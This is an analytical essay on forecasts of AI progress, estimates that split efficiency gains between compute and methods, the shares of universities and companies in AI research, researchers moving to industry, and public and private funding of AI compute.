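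Forecasters have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict the best AI score on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected about 13% by June 2022, but the result was 50%. In FRI's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

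Forecasters may have erred most about research mathematics. VentureBeat reports that researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems that top journals would publish, and 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI announced its solution to one of those, Navier–Stokes, three years after the survey. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that he and Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. The claim was still unverified when Common Dreams reported it. Later that month the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The 27-year forecast now looks far too long, even if one of these results fails or Alpöge deserves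 most of the credit for the second.

People have tended to predict general intelligence too early and particular achievements too late. Forecasters underestimated how well developers could train a system for a well-defined test. But general intelligence also includes everything that nobody has thought to test, and earlier forecasters may have underestimated that part. Someone who now extrapolates from mathematics to all intellectual work could repeat Simon's mistake.

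The AI Futures Project has made both kinds of error, and it publicly grades its own forecasts. *AI 2027* was a fast scenario even by its writers' standards. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* put it at roughly the 80th percentile for speed, and Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028. The group's *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

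The dates then moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him enough to cut the time horizon he thought a system would need from three years to one. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon would be enough, or whether any would. By November the group thought AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the original scenario, and Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

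Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is better than defending it, but a median that moves by three years after one report was never very firm, and this one could move back. Mowshowitz similarly argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that when progress is exponential, a small change in how fast it accelerates can move the predicted date a long way. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

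Ramez Naam thinks the group is relying on the wrong data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, he argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is messier. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. Between June and October, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

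METR's estimate is about Anthropic, while Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable detail. Both findings could therefore be right if Anthropic is ahead of its rivals. They could also both be right if AI is improving quickly at tasks with clear scores, which METR measured, and slowly at other tasks. In that case, Naam's data would better indicate when companies can do without human researchers.

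## How much of AI's progress came from university ideas

People who expect universities to supply AI's missing ideas usually argue from history. The Atlantic Council, for example, traces deep learning and reinforcement learning to federally funded academic laboratories. The strength of this argument depends on who had the ideas and how much those ideas contributed to AI's progress, some of which came from bigger computers.

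### Dividing progress between compute and methods

Researchers usually measure the gain from a better method by how much compute it saves. *Effective compute* is the compute a developer uses multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If efficiency has grown tenfold and compute a hundredfold, effective compute has grown a thousandfold, with two of the three factors of ten coming from compute and one from better methods.

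The trouble is that developers improved their methods and bought bigger computers in the same years. A model from 2020 beats one from 2015 for both reasons, and hardly anyone has trained the 2015 design on a 2020 computer to see the difference. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to separate the two causes statistically. They collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and began with a known formula for how well a model predicts text:

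L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error, N is its number of parameters, and D is the amount of text it was trained on. E is the error that would remain however large the model, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then let each parameter and each word of text count for more every year, with their value growing at a fixed rate. The rate that best fits the data is their estimate of algorithmic progress.

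"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. It estimates that better methods improved performance between 2014 and 2023 as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Compute grew about a millionfold, so it accounts for slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute.

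Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values, a technique from game theory, to divide the improvement in language models between better methods and greater scale. Suppose a better method alone would raise a score by 10 points, more compute alone by 20, and the two together by 50. The method adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes after the compute. Its Shapley value is the average, 20 points, which leaves 30 for compute. On this measure, larger models and more text explain 60–95% of the improvement, and better methods explain 5–40%. The share due to methods shrank as developers spent more on computers. Methods explain about 41% of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 one, but only 19% of the improvement from the same 2012 network to GPT-3.

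These figures are uncertain. No pair of models in the data shows a gain of 22,000, or even 10,000. The calculation also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date, which is plainly false. In Epoch AI's review *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reports researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine. Ho calls the objection "potentially quite devastating" for his own paper.

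In December 2025 Epoch AI published an estimate that used a different approach. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale of capability, the method that also produces the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then looked at families of models that a developer had trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute. Within a family, the extra capability must come from the extra compute:

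capability = k log(compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b represents the quality of the recipe. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year and k averaged 0.168. The compute needed to reach a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

The sixfold estimate has a range of 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. Only three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough public data. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold gain a year and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold gain, and nobody knows why they differ. When the researchers followed the models with the best recipes, whether or not those models were the most capable, they found a ninefold gain a year, with a range of 3 to 40. Google DeepMind paid for the work and employs two of the five authors.

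The paper's figures also give a rough estimate of how much recent progress came from better methods. Leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, and better methods with no extra compute would have added about 0.3 of that, or a little over half. But the 0.3 could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5, so the share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine-tenths.

In the review, Ho guesses that efficiency now grows tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. He adds that his guess could easily change. Other estimates are often around threefold or fourfold a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three estimates that seem to agree measure different things, because two are about training models and one is about running finished ones.

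### Two changes that needed large computers

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which inventions produced the estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. They trained small modern transformers, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the network then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings predicts a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, the kind of network the transformer replaced, but the actual combined gain was 7.9-fold because their effects partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for changes they could not test, such as better data, the total gain stayed below 100-fold.

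Gundlach and colleagues attribute this to a few inventions that save a larger share of compute as training runs grow. In their experiments, a modern transformer needed about 1/8 as much compute as an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, but only 1/29 as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the compute used by leading models in 2023, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

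The other such invention corrected earlier advice on how developers should divide additional computing power between more parameters and more text. OpenAI researchers gave that advice in 2020, and it put too much weight on parameters. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that the two should grow in equal proportion. The choice makes little difference on a small computer, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 2023 scale the correction reduced the computing power needed 3.7-fold, assuming that developers had been following the earlier advice.

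All the changes together come to about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. Measured in factors of ten, as before, the transformer accounts for 72% of that and the two changes together for 88%. The calculation extrapolates far beyond the experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the LSTM runs used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute of a leading model in 2023. A small error in the slope of either curve would greatly change the transformer's estimated 352-fold gain.

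In their 2024 model, Ho and colleagues had attributed only about a fifth of the total gain to the transformer. The estimates differ mainly because Ho and colleagues assumed that the transformer's advantage stayed close to sevenfold regardless of computing power, whereas Gundlach and colleagues let it grow with computing power. The experiments support growth, at least over the small range they cover.

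If the advantage does grow with compute, progress can't be divided cleanly between compute and methods. The transformer's efficiency gain was about eightfold on a small computer and perhaps 352-fold on the largest, so the larger gain required both the invention and the larger computer. A company that spent ten times as much on compute would have recorded more "algorithmic progress" without anyone having a new idea. Gundlach and colleagues add that the rate of progress depends on the baseline. As transformers of a current type get larger, their efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twofold relative to a plain transformer.

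This also means that universities gained less than companies from the same published ideas. For someone with a very small computer, the decade's better methods might reduce the computation needed by about 20-fold, which is less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would have brought in that time.

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress is better training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. Over the period, better text cut the computation needed 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The 2019 collection was web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection came from a search of the whole web, filtered by a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model. Patel and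 Han warn that filtering probably matters more for small models than for large ones. They also think the 3.7-fold figure understates the value of the work on recipes. Much of that work went into stopping very large training runs from breaking down, which saves no computation on small runs that would have succeeded anyway.

### Who published the methods

The table lists eleven influential methods with the paper that made each widely known.

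| Method | Year | Authors' employers | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation: works out how much each parameter contributed to an error | 1986 | University of California, San Diego; Carnegie Mellon | US Office of Naval Research; a private foundation |
| Long short-term memory (LSTM): keeps information over a long sequence | 1997 | Technical University of Munich; IDSIA, a Swiss institute | German Research Foundation |
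| AlexNet: recognises images with a deep network | 2012 | University of Toronto | Canadian research agencies |
| Attention: picks out the parts of a text relevant to the next word | 2014 | University of Montreal; Jacobs University Bremen | Mainly Canadian research agencies |
| Adam: sets the size of each parameter's steps during training | 2014 | Universities of Amsterdam and Toronto | Google, through a fellowship for one author |
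| Diffusion models: make images by learning to remove noise | 2015 | Stanford; University of California, Berkeley | US Office of Naval Research; foundations |
| Transformer: builds a whole language network around attention | 2017 | Google, with an intern from the University of Toronto | Google |
| Learning from human feedback: trains a model on people's choices between its answers | 2017 | OpenAI; DeepMind | The companies |
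| Scaling laws: predict performance from compute, parameters and text | 2020 | OpenAI; one author also at Johns Hopkins | OpenAI |
| FlashAttention: calculates attention with less traffic to slow memory | 2022 | Stanford; University at Buffalo | US agencies; companies |
| Group relative policy optimisation: compares several answers to one problem and strengthens the better ones | 2024 | DeepSeek, with students from Tsinghua and Peking universities | DeepSeek |

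Universities and public institutes published seven of the eleven. The Atlantic Council is therefore right that much of deep learning came from academic laboratories. It is only partly right that these were "federally funded", if that means funded by the United States, because Canada and Germany paid for LSTM, AlexNet and attention. The claim is more accurate for reinforcement learning, since Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed much of it at the University of Massachusetts with money from the US Air Force.

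Six of the seven university methods appeared by 2015, and all four company methods appeared in 2017 or later. These dates matter as much as the total for predicting the next ten years, because the total gives a paper from 1986 the same weight as one from 2024.

Weighting the methods by their measured effect gives a very different result. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct to the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, both published by companies. Adam's measured effect is small. FlashAttention doesn't count as a gain because it saves time without reducing the number of calculations, although developers of large models depend on methods like it. Diffusion models are also missing because the measurements cover only text.

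But that weighting favours companies partly because it begins with the LSTM, which universities had already produced. It also credits the transformer entirely to Google. Google's researchers took attention from the Montreal paper of three years earlier, which had added it to an older kind of network. They showed that a network could work without the older part. Nobody has a good way to divide the 352-fold gain between those two papers.

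Tracing an idea further back can shift credit toward companies or toward universities. AlexNet was a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns all over an image, and Yann LeCun developed such networks at AT&T's Bell Labs in the late 1980s. But researchers at the University of Texas were training programs on human feedback about eight years before OpenAI and DeepMind published their method.

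### AlexNet

AlexNet is the favourite example of a university idea that changed AI. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton was a professor at the University of Toronto who had spent decades on neural networks, which most researchers considered a dead end. He and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered AlexNet in that year's ImageNet contest. Each program had five guesses to identify what was in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. AlexNet's guesses missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, according to *연봉 격차 넘어 GPU·데이터까지… 최전선 AI 연구도 기업 중심으로*, an article in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo.

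Krizhevsky programmed AlexNet on a single computer with two Nvidia graphics cards and spent about a year adjusting and retraining it, according to the University of Toronto's *Neural net behind Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize to be preserved*. Hinton says Sutskever thought they should do it, Krizhevsky made it work, and he himself "got the Nobel Prize". Very few machine learning researchers used neural networks before AlexNet, and nearly all of them did afterwards.

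The Chinese company Baidu soon offered $12 million for the work. As Cade Metz recounts in *Genius Makers*, Hinton wondered whether he could get a better offer, and on the advice of a Toronto lawyer he set up a company, DNNresearch, with his two students. It had no products and no other staff. Hinton then held an auction from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe, taking bids by email from Baidu, Google, Microsoft and a two-year-old start-up named DeepMind.

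The bids reached $44 million. Segye Ilbo says the three could have got more but stopped the bidding because they wanted to work at Google, which bought the company in March 2013. It also says the final price was never published, but The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2025) says Google paid $44 million.

Krizhevsky and Sutskever moved to Google, while Hinton kept his professorship and worked there part-time. Google had given his university group $600,000 shortly before it announced the purchase. The chance to run larger models was an attraction as well as the money. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, told MIT Technology Review that the company had asked Hinton whether he would like to run models "100 times bigger than anyone else's".

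The AlexNet code also went to Google. A Google team and the Computer History Museum worked for five years to get it released, and the museum published it in March 2025 (*CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public*, 2025). By then the delay hardly mattered, because the 2012 paper described the network well enough for others to rebuild it.

AlexNet supports the case for universities in one important way: Hinton's group worked for years on an unfashionable method, then needed only two graphics cards to show that it worked. But the group also relied on Nvidia's chips, the Bell Labs design and more than a million labelled photographs, which Fei-Fei Li's university group had organised. Within months of this success, both of Hinton's students on the project had left the university for Google. A well-known 2014 paper on translating sentences with LSTMs, with Sutskever as lead author, therefore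 counts as Google's.

In 2014 Google DeepMind hired the seven founders of two Oxford University spin-offs. Three of them were professors who kept joint posts with the university. In 2016 Apple bought Turi, which had grown out of an open-source project at the University of Washington, and put Turi's founder, Professor Carlos Guestrin, in charge of machine learning.

### Novelty and impact

Famous methods are rare, so comparing ordinary papers may be more informative. In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of thousands of papers from AI conferences between 1995 and 2020. They grouped the papers by whether they were written entirely by university researchers, entirely by industry researchers, or by both together. They knew of no earlier study comparing the novelty of the two sectors' papers.

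Liang and colleagues measured novelty by looking at which earlier works a paper cites together. A paper is "atypical" if it combines works that are rarely cited together. In 2020 the median atypicality of university papers was 2.8 times that of industry papers. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for field, team size, and the authors' seniority and reputation.

Industry papers published in 2015 were 74% more likely than university papers to be among the most cited 10% five years later. Industry papers were also more "disruptive", meaning that later papers tended to cite them without citing the work they built on. In a separate list of well-known models, industry teams produced 25 state-of-the-art models in 2022 and university teams produced two.

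Papers by mixed teams of university and industry researchers were cited the most, though much of that lead disappeared once Liang and colleagues adjusted for the teams' larger size. In novelty, these papers resembled those of whichever group led the team. Mixed-team papers with university researchers as first and last authors were more unusual but less cited than those with industry researchers in both positions.

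The pattern may be specific to AI. Liang and colleagues mention a study of Italian science from 2010 to 2017 in which papers by industry teams had less impact than those by university teams.

The novelty result is weaker evidence for universities than it first appears, because an unusual combination of citations isn't necessarily a good new idea. One of the highly atypical papers that Liang and colleagues describe is a conference workshop paper that applied a statistical technique to chest X-rays. That work is useful, but it isn't the kind of breakthrough people say AI needs. In other fields, novel papers often receive few citations at first and catch up later, but the university papers here never caught up. Perhaps AI moves so fast that a paper nobody notices in its first year is soon out of date.

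Citations are also a doubtful measure of value. Researchers cite a leading model because they have to compare their own with it, so a company that can afford to build one gets those citations almost automatically. The data stop in 2020, before the leading companies became secretive. Most of the industry authors had also trained at universities, and counting affiliations leaves out that contribution.

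### From past ideas to future ones

The universities' share of past progress is large or tiny depending on what one counts. They published seven of the eleven methods in the table, but they account for a small part of the efficiency gains since the LSTM. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts one notable model from universities in 2025 and 87 from industry. The count of methods is the better guide to where ideas come from, but seven out of eleven is still a poor basis for a forecast.

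The table has only eleven methods. Even if they were a random sample of important ideas, seven out of eleven would be consistent with a true university share anywhere from about 31% to 89%. But they were chosen because they are famous, and methods become famous when they end up in successful products, which companies build. The table leaves out university ideas that would have worked but that no company tried at full size. It also leaves out ideas that companies have kept secret, and there are probably more of those now than in 2015. The first omission makes the university share look too low and the second makes it look too high, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

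The total also doesn't measure how productive each sector is. University teams wrote most of the papers in Liang and colleagues' data. If they wrote 80% of all papers and had 64% of the important ideas, the average university paper would be less than half as likely as the average industry paper to contain an important idea. University research might still be excellent value if it is cheap, but the claim that universities are unusually good at having ideas would be weaker.

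Some researchers are also hard to assign to either universities or industry. Diederik Kingma, the first author of the Adam paper, was a doctoral student in Amsterdam on a Google fellowship, and according to its acknowledgements, the paper would probably not have existed without Google DeepMind's support. Jared Kaplan was a physics professor at Johns Hopkins when he worked out the scaling laws with OpenAI. Tri Dao, who led the work on FlashAttention as a student at Stanford, became both a professor at Princeton and chief scientist of a company.

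How much compute it takes to see that an idea works is a better guide to the future than any of these counts. Gundlach and colleagues worry that an important method may look unimpressive on a small computer, so that only a company would discover its value. Their results give this only limited support. The transformer had by far the largest gain that depended on scale, but even in tiny experiments it cut the compute needed about eightfold, which a university group would certainly have noticed. The Chinchilla correction is a much better example of what they fear, because it made almost no difference until models were large.

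Universities seem well placed to find methods like AlexNet and FlashAttention, whose benefits show up on a few chips. They could even find methods like the transformer, although they would need someone else's computers to learn how valuable it was. They are badly placed to learn how to manage a very large training run. Post-training on difficult tasks is harder to classify. Group relative policy optimisation is simple enough for a student to try on a small model, but Epoch AI suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time. If many of the remaining ideas are like that, a professor could have the right idea, test it properly on a small model and give it up because it didn't work.

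## Where AI research is done now and who pays for it

Companies build nearly all the leading AI models, while universities write most of the papers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 came from industry, one from academia, five from collaborations between the two and two from other organisations. Academia produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, compared with 12.4% for government institutions, 11.5% for industry and 4.6% for non-profits. Either measure alone can give a misleading picture of how much universities contribute.

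### Counting models and counting papers

Epoch AI's staff choose the notable models by hand. A model can qualify by advancing the state of the art, which usually takes a very large computer, so the count partly shows who can afford one. The count also leaves out research that doesn't produce a model. For example, Stanford would get no credit for FlashAttention even if every model on the list used it. Just three companies, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, account for 42 of the 95 models.

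Academia alone produced only one model, but universities also contributed to others. Tsinghua University in Beijing took part in four, so at least three of those were joint projects with partners outside academia.

The publication count has a different fault, because it treats all papers alike. There were about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, or 41% of everything published in computer science. A program sorts them by topic, so a student's paper on counting cars with a standard image-recognition network would count as much as the paper that introduced the transformer. The count covers only work in English, and the sector shares exclude papers whose authors have no known affiliation. There may be many of those, because Stanford HAI could not assign even a country to 39% of the papers. Above all, the count misses discoveries that companies keep secret, and companies now withhold a great deal,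 including the training code of most notable models.

Citations are one way to give important papers more weight. Academia produced more of the 100 most-cited AI papers than any other sector in every year from 2021 to 2024. Industry produced 17 of them in 2021, 19 in 2022 and only six in 2024. Liang and colleagues found that industry's papers from 2015 were much more likely than universities' to be highly cited. That pattern now looks reversed, since industry produces 11.5% of publications but only 6% of the top 100.

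The fall is partly due to how industry papers are counted, though. Google contributed to seven of the top papers of 2024 and Microsoft to five, but only six are counted as industry papers, so that count must leave out papers that company researchers wrote with people elsewhere. Papers from 2024 have also had little time to collect citations, so the list will change. The simplest explanation for the rest of the fall is that companies publish less of their best work. If so, citations have become a worse guide to who is doing important research.

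### Where the researchers work

The best evidence on where AI researchers work, at least in the United States, comes from Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026). Earlier studies mostly followed researchers through their papers, so they lost track of people who joined a company and stopped publishing. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* links published researchers to the Census Bureau's quarterly records of each person's employer and earnings, and so can follow 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021, whether or not they kept publishing.

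The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Over roughly the same period, industry's share of AI patents rose from 86% to 95%, but its share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%.

The 68% is best understood as the share of people with some record in AI research who work outside universities, rather than the share of AI research that companies do. "Industry" means any employer other than a college or university, including hospitals. People count as AI researchers from their first paper onwards if they publish most in AI or a neighbouring field such as data science. A student who wrote one such paper and then took an ordinary programming job would therefore count as an AI researcher in industry, but the data miss company researchers who have never published anything.

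Pay is an obvious reason to leave universities for industry. An AI researcher at the 99th percentile of earnings in industry made about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, both in 2015 dollars. The equivalent university researcher's pay rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap therefore grew about fivefold, from $294,000 to $1.5 million a year. These figures exclude any gains on shares and unexercised options.

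Most researchers face a much smaller gap. Between 2011 and 2021, men earned an average of $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in academia, while women earned $113,000 in industry and $77,000 in academia. Even these figures probably exaggerate what a professor would gain by moving, because the academic averages include doctoral students and part-time lecturers.

The share of academic AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% during the 2010s and early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. At 6.6% a year, about half of a group of young academics would leave within ten years, though some would come back. About 70% of those who left stayed in industry for the next five years.

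After 2017, young researchers moved more often to companies that were at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees. The yearly rate rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for other employers stayed flat. Akcigit and colleagues link this to the transformer, which large companies had the data and computers to exploit. Part of the rise may be due to large companies reaching the 20-year threshold. Google, founded in 1998, would have met it only from about 2018.

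Akcigit and colleagues measured how moving to industry affects academics' work by comparing those who moved with academics of the same age and field who changed universities at the same time. This is more reliable than comparing them with academics who stayed put, because people who change jobs may differ from those who don't. Three years later, those who had moved to industry were publishing 64% fewer papers and earning 63% more than expected from the comparison group. They also received more than six times as many patents, but this was from a low base, as their chance of getting any patent in a given year rose by only six percentage points.

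Akcigit and colleagues interpret this as a shift from open science to proprietary innovation. That seems right for the papers, but patents are harder to interpret. A company must describe its invention publicly to get a patent, even though the patent stops others from using the invention freely. Neither count includes the most closed research, which companies keep as trade secrets.

Some researchers hold both kinds of job. The share of academic AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. The true share is probably higher, because the records leave out most consulting.

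These data end in 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released, so they miss the boom that followed. The gap in pay at the top has very probably grown since then. The supply of researchers may also have changed. Only 45% of AI researchers in US industry between 2011 and 2021 were born in the United States, and Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the country has fallen by 89% since 2017, including a drop of 80% in the last year alone. If the decline continues, companies and universities will both have fewer people to hire, and universities are less able to compete on pay.

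### Company and government money

The largest figure in most discussions of AI funding is capital spending, the money companies spend on buildings, equipment and other long-lasting assets. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the spending plans that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft gave investors in October. The table compares this total with some of the other sums that pay for AI and AI research.

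| Who pays | Amount | Period | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion | 2026 | Data centres, chips and other property |
| One leading AI company | $5–6 billion | Each year | Experiments |
| US government | About $3.3 billion | Each year | AI research and development |
| Donors of nine large gifts | About $1.4 billion | Several years | A hospital, professors, new colleges, computing |
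| US National Science Foundation | $100 million | Five years | Up to ten regional AI hubs |
| US National Science Foundation | $35 million | Five years | The national AI resource's operations center |

Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. The four companies' total is nearly three times what it was two years ago, according to Chang (2026) in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that, with Oracle included, the five companies spent $230.4 billion in their most recent quarter, or about $2.5 billion a day. At that rate, they spend as much in 32 hours as the US government budgets for AI research and development in a year.

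This comparison is unfair because most of the companies' money does not pay for research. In the third quarter, about a third of Amazon's capital spending went to businesses other than its cloud division, and the cloud division mainly builds data centres to rent to customers. It is fairer to compare federal spending with what one leading company spends on experiments. By the estimates Patel cited, that company probably spends more on experiments than the US government spends on all AI research and development, including salaries, but less than twice as much. The four companies' capital spending is more than 200 times the federal figure.

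Capital spending also matters for research, because the chips that answer customers' questions can also run experiments. A company with hundreds of thousands of chips can try an idea at full size if its managers think the idea is worth it. Universities don't have chips serving customers that they could redirect to research.

The companies may not be able to keep spending this much. PYMNTS found that the five spent $31.8 billion more in the quarter than their operations brought in, and that only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. In a November survey by Bank of America, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a cut within six months. But Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, because three of them have already told investors to expect higher spending. Even if they halved their spending, they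 would still spend over 100 times the federal research figure.

Federal funding has been flat for four years, according to the Atlantic Council, so inflation has reduced what it buys. In 2022 the CHIPS and Science Act authorised much larger budgets for the agencies that fund this kind of research, but Congress has not provided the money. Some of the $3.3 billion pays for work at government laboratories and companies rather than universities.

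### Public computing in the United States

The US government's main attempt to give academics more compute is the National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, began it as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers apply to use computers, data and models that government agencies and companies provide. GovExec (2026) lists Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among the partners. NSF says the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects by September 2026.

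That month NSF set up an operations center to turn the pilot into a lasting program. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run it with colleagues in Texas, under an award that Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, puts at $35 million over five years. They will train and support users, coordinate resource providers, and build a single website where researchers can request resources. Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of NSF's call for proposals, states that the award covers neither research nor buying infrastructure, so the money does not pay for chips.

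NSF's other new programme works similarly. The agency plans to spend $100 million on up to ten regional hubs, in which universities, companies, foundations and state governments would pool their computing. Each hub will get $4 million to $12 million over five years for coordination and training, but the partners have to provide the computers themselves, according to CC Daily's *NSF launches $100M AI hub program* (2026). NSF has also awarded $83 million for systems that store and share research data.

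So NSF pays people to organise computing and mostly relies on others to supply it. If a $10 million grant persuades a state and a few companies to build a $200 million computer, researchers gain far more computing than the grant could have bought. But academics' access then depends on what companies choose to give, and academics might want to criticise some of those companies' models.

NAIRR's future is not secure either. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, and Congress has not established NAIRR in law, although GovExec describes it as becoming a permanent part of NSF's infrastructure. A bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish it in law, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

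### Gifts to universities

Rich donors have given universities more than NSF's new programmes have. Observer lists nine major gifts for AI, totalling about $1.4 billion. More than half is $750 million from Michael and Susan Dell to the University of Texas at Austin. The gift centres on a hospital designed around AI and also supports the university's supercomputing centre. Another $100 million is for cancer research at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco. The University of Southern California is using $200 million to bring AI into fields from medicine to the arts, and Bowdoin College will spend $50 million largely on what AI means for ethics, work and relationships.

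These are worthwhile projects, but most of them apply AI or study its effects. They would contribute little to the new learning methods that LeCun or Sutskever think are missing. The University of Wisconsin–Madison comes closer, with $100 million for a new college of computing and AI that will add 50 faculty positions.

Among donors, the foundation of Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his wife Lori most directly addresses the shortage of compute. It buys time on Nvidia's chips from the cloud company CoreWeave and gives it to universities and non-profit research institutes. By May 2026 it had donated computing worth $108.3 million. The purchases also bring business to CoreWeave, in which Nvidia has invested $2 billion.

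### Europe and China

European governments have been more willing to buy the computers themselves. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The European Union paid half of its €500 million cost and German authorities paid the rest. The University of Bristol runs Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 similar chips and cost the British government £225 million. Researchers in every science can apply to use these machines, so AI researchers have to share them with people who model the climate or design drugs.

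These computers are powerful even by company standards. Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model, which was among the best in the world in mid-2024, took 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. JUPITER's chips are of the same generation, so it could do the same training in about eight weeks if it ran nothing else. But JUPITER has only about 0.14% of the world's AI computing capacity. Stanford HAI puts the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, and that total has been more than tripling every year.

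Public researchers in Switzerland have shown that they can train a fairly large language model from start to finish. In September 2025 the federal institutes of technology in Zurich and Lausanne and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model. They trained it on up to 4,096 chips of a public supercomputer and published the weights, the code and the means to rebuild the training data, so anyone can find out how they made it. Apertus was well behind the best company models.

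In China, universities, companies and the state are harder to separate. Government institutions write 25% of Chinese AI papers and industry writes 18%, compared with about a quarter written by industry in the United States. In 2021, the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen worked with Huawei on a language model with 200 billion parameters, using 2,048 Huawei chips. In 2023, Fudan University in Shanghai opened a cluster of about a thousand chips that it had built with Alibaba.

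In China, the state also pays for more of the computing. Bank of America forecast in 2025 that capital spending on AI in China would reach 600–700 billion yuan that year (up to about $98 billion), with the government providing up to 400 billion yuan. The forecast covers spending on infrastructure rather than research funding, and it doesn't show how much of the computing university researchers can use. Researchers in China contributed to 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 for 2021, while the United States fell from 64 to 46.

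### What a small cluster can do

An academic can typically use one to eight AI chips, though some universities have far more. Princeton announced a cluster of 300 H100s in 2024, and the University of Texas at Austin announced one of 600, but whole departments share these clusters. A server with eight H100s is therefore a reasonable example of what a single research group might have.

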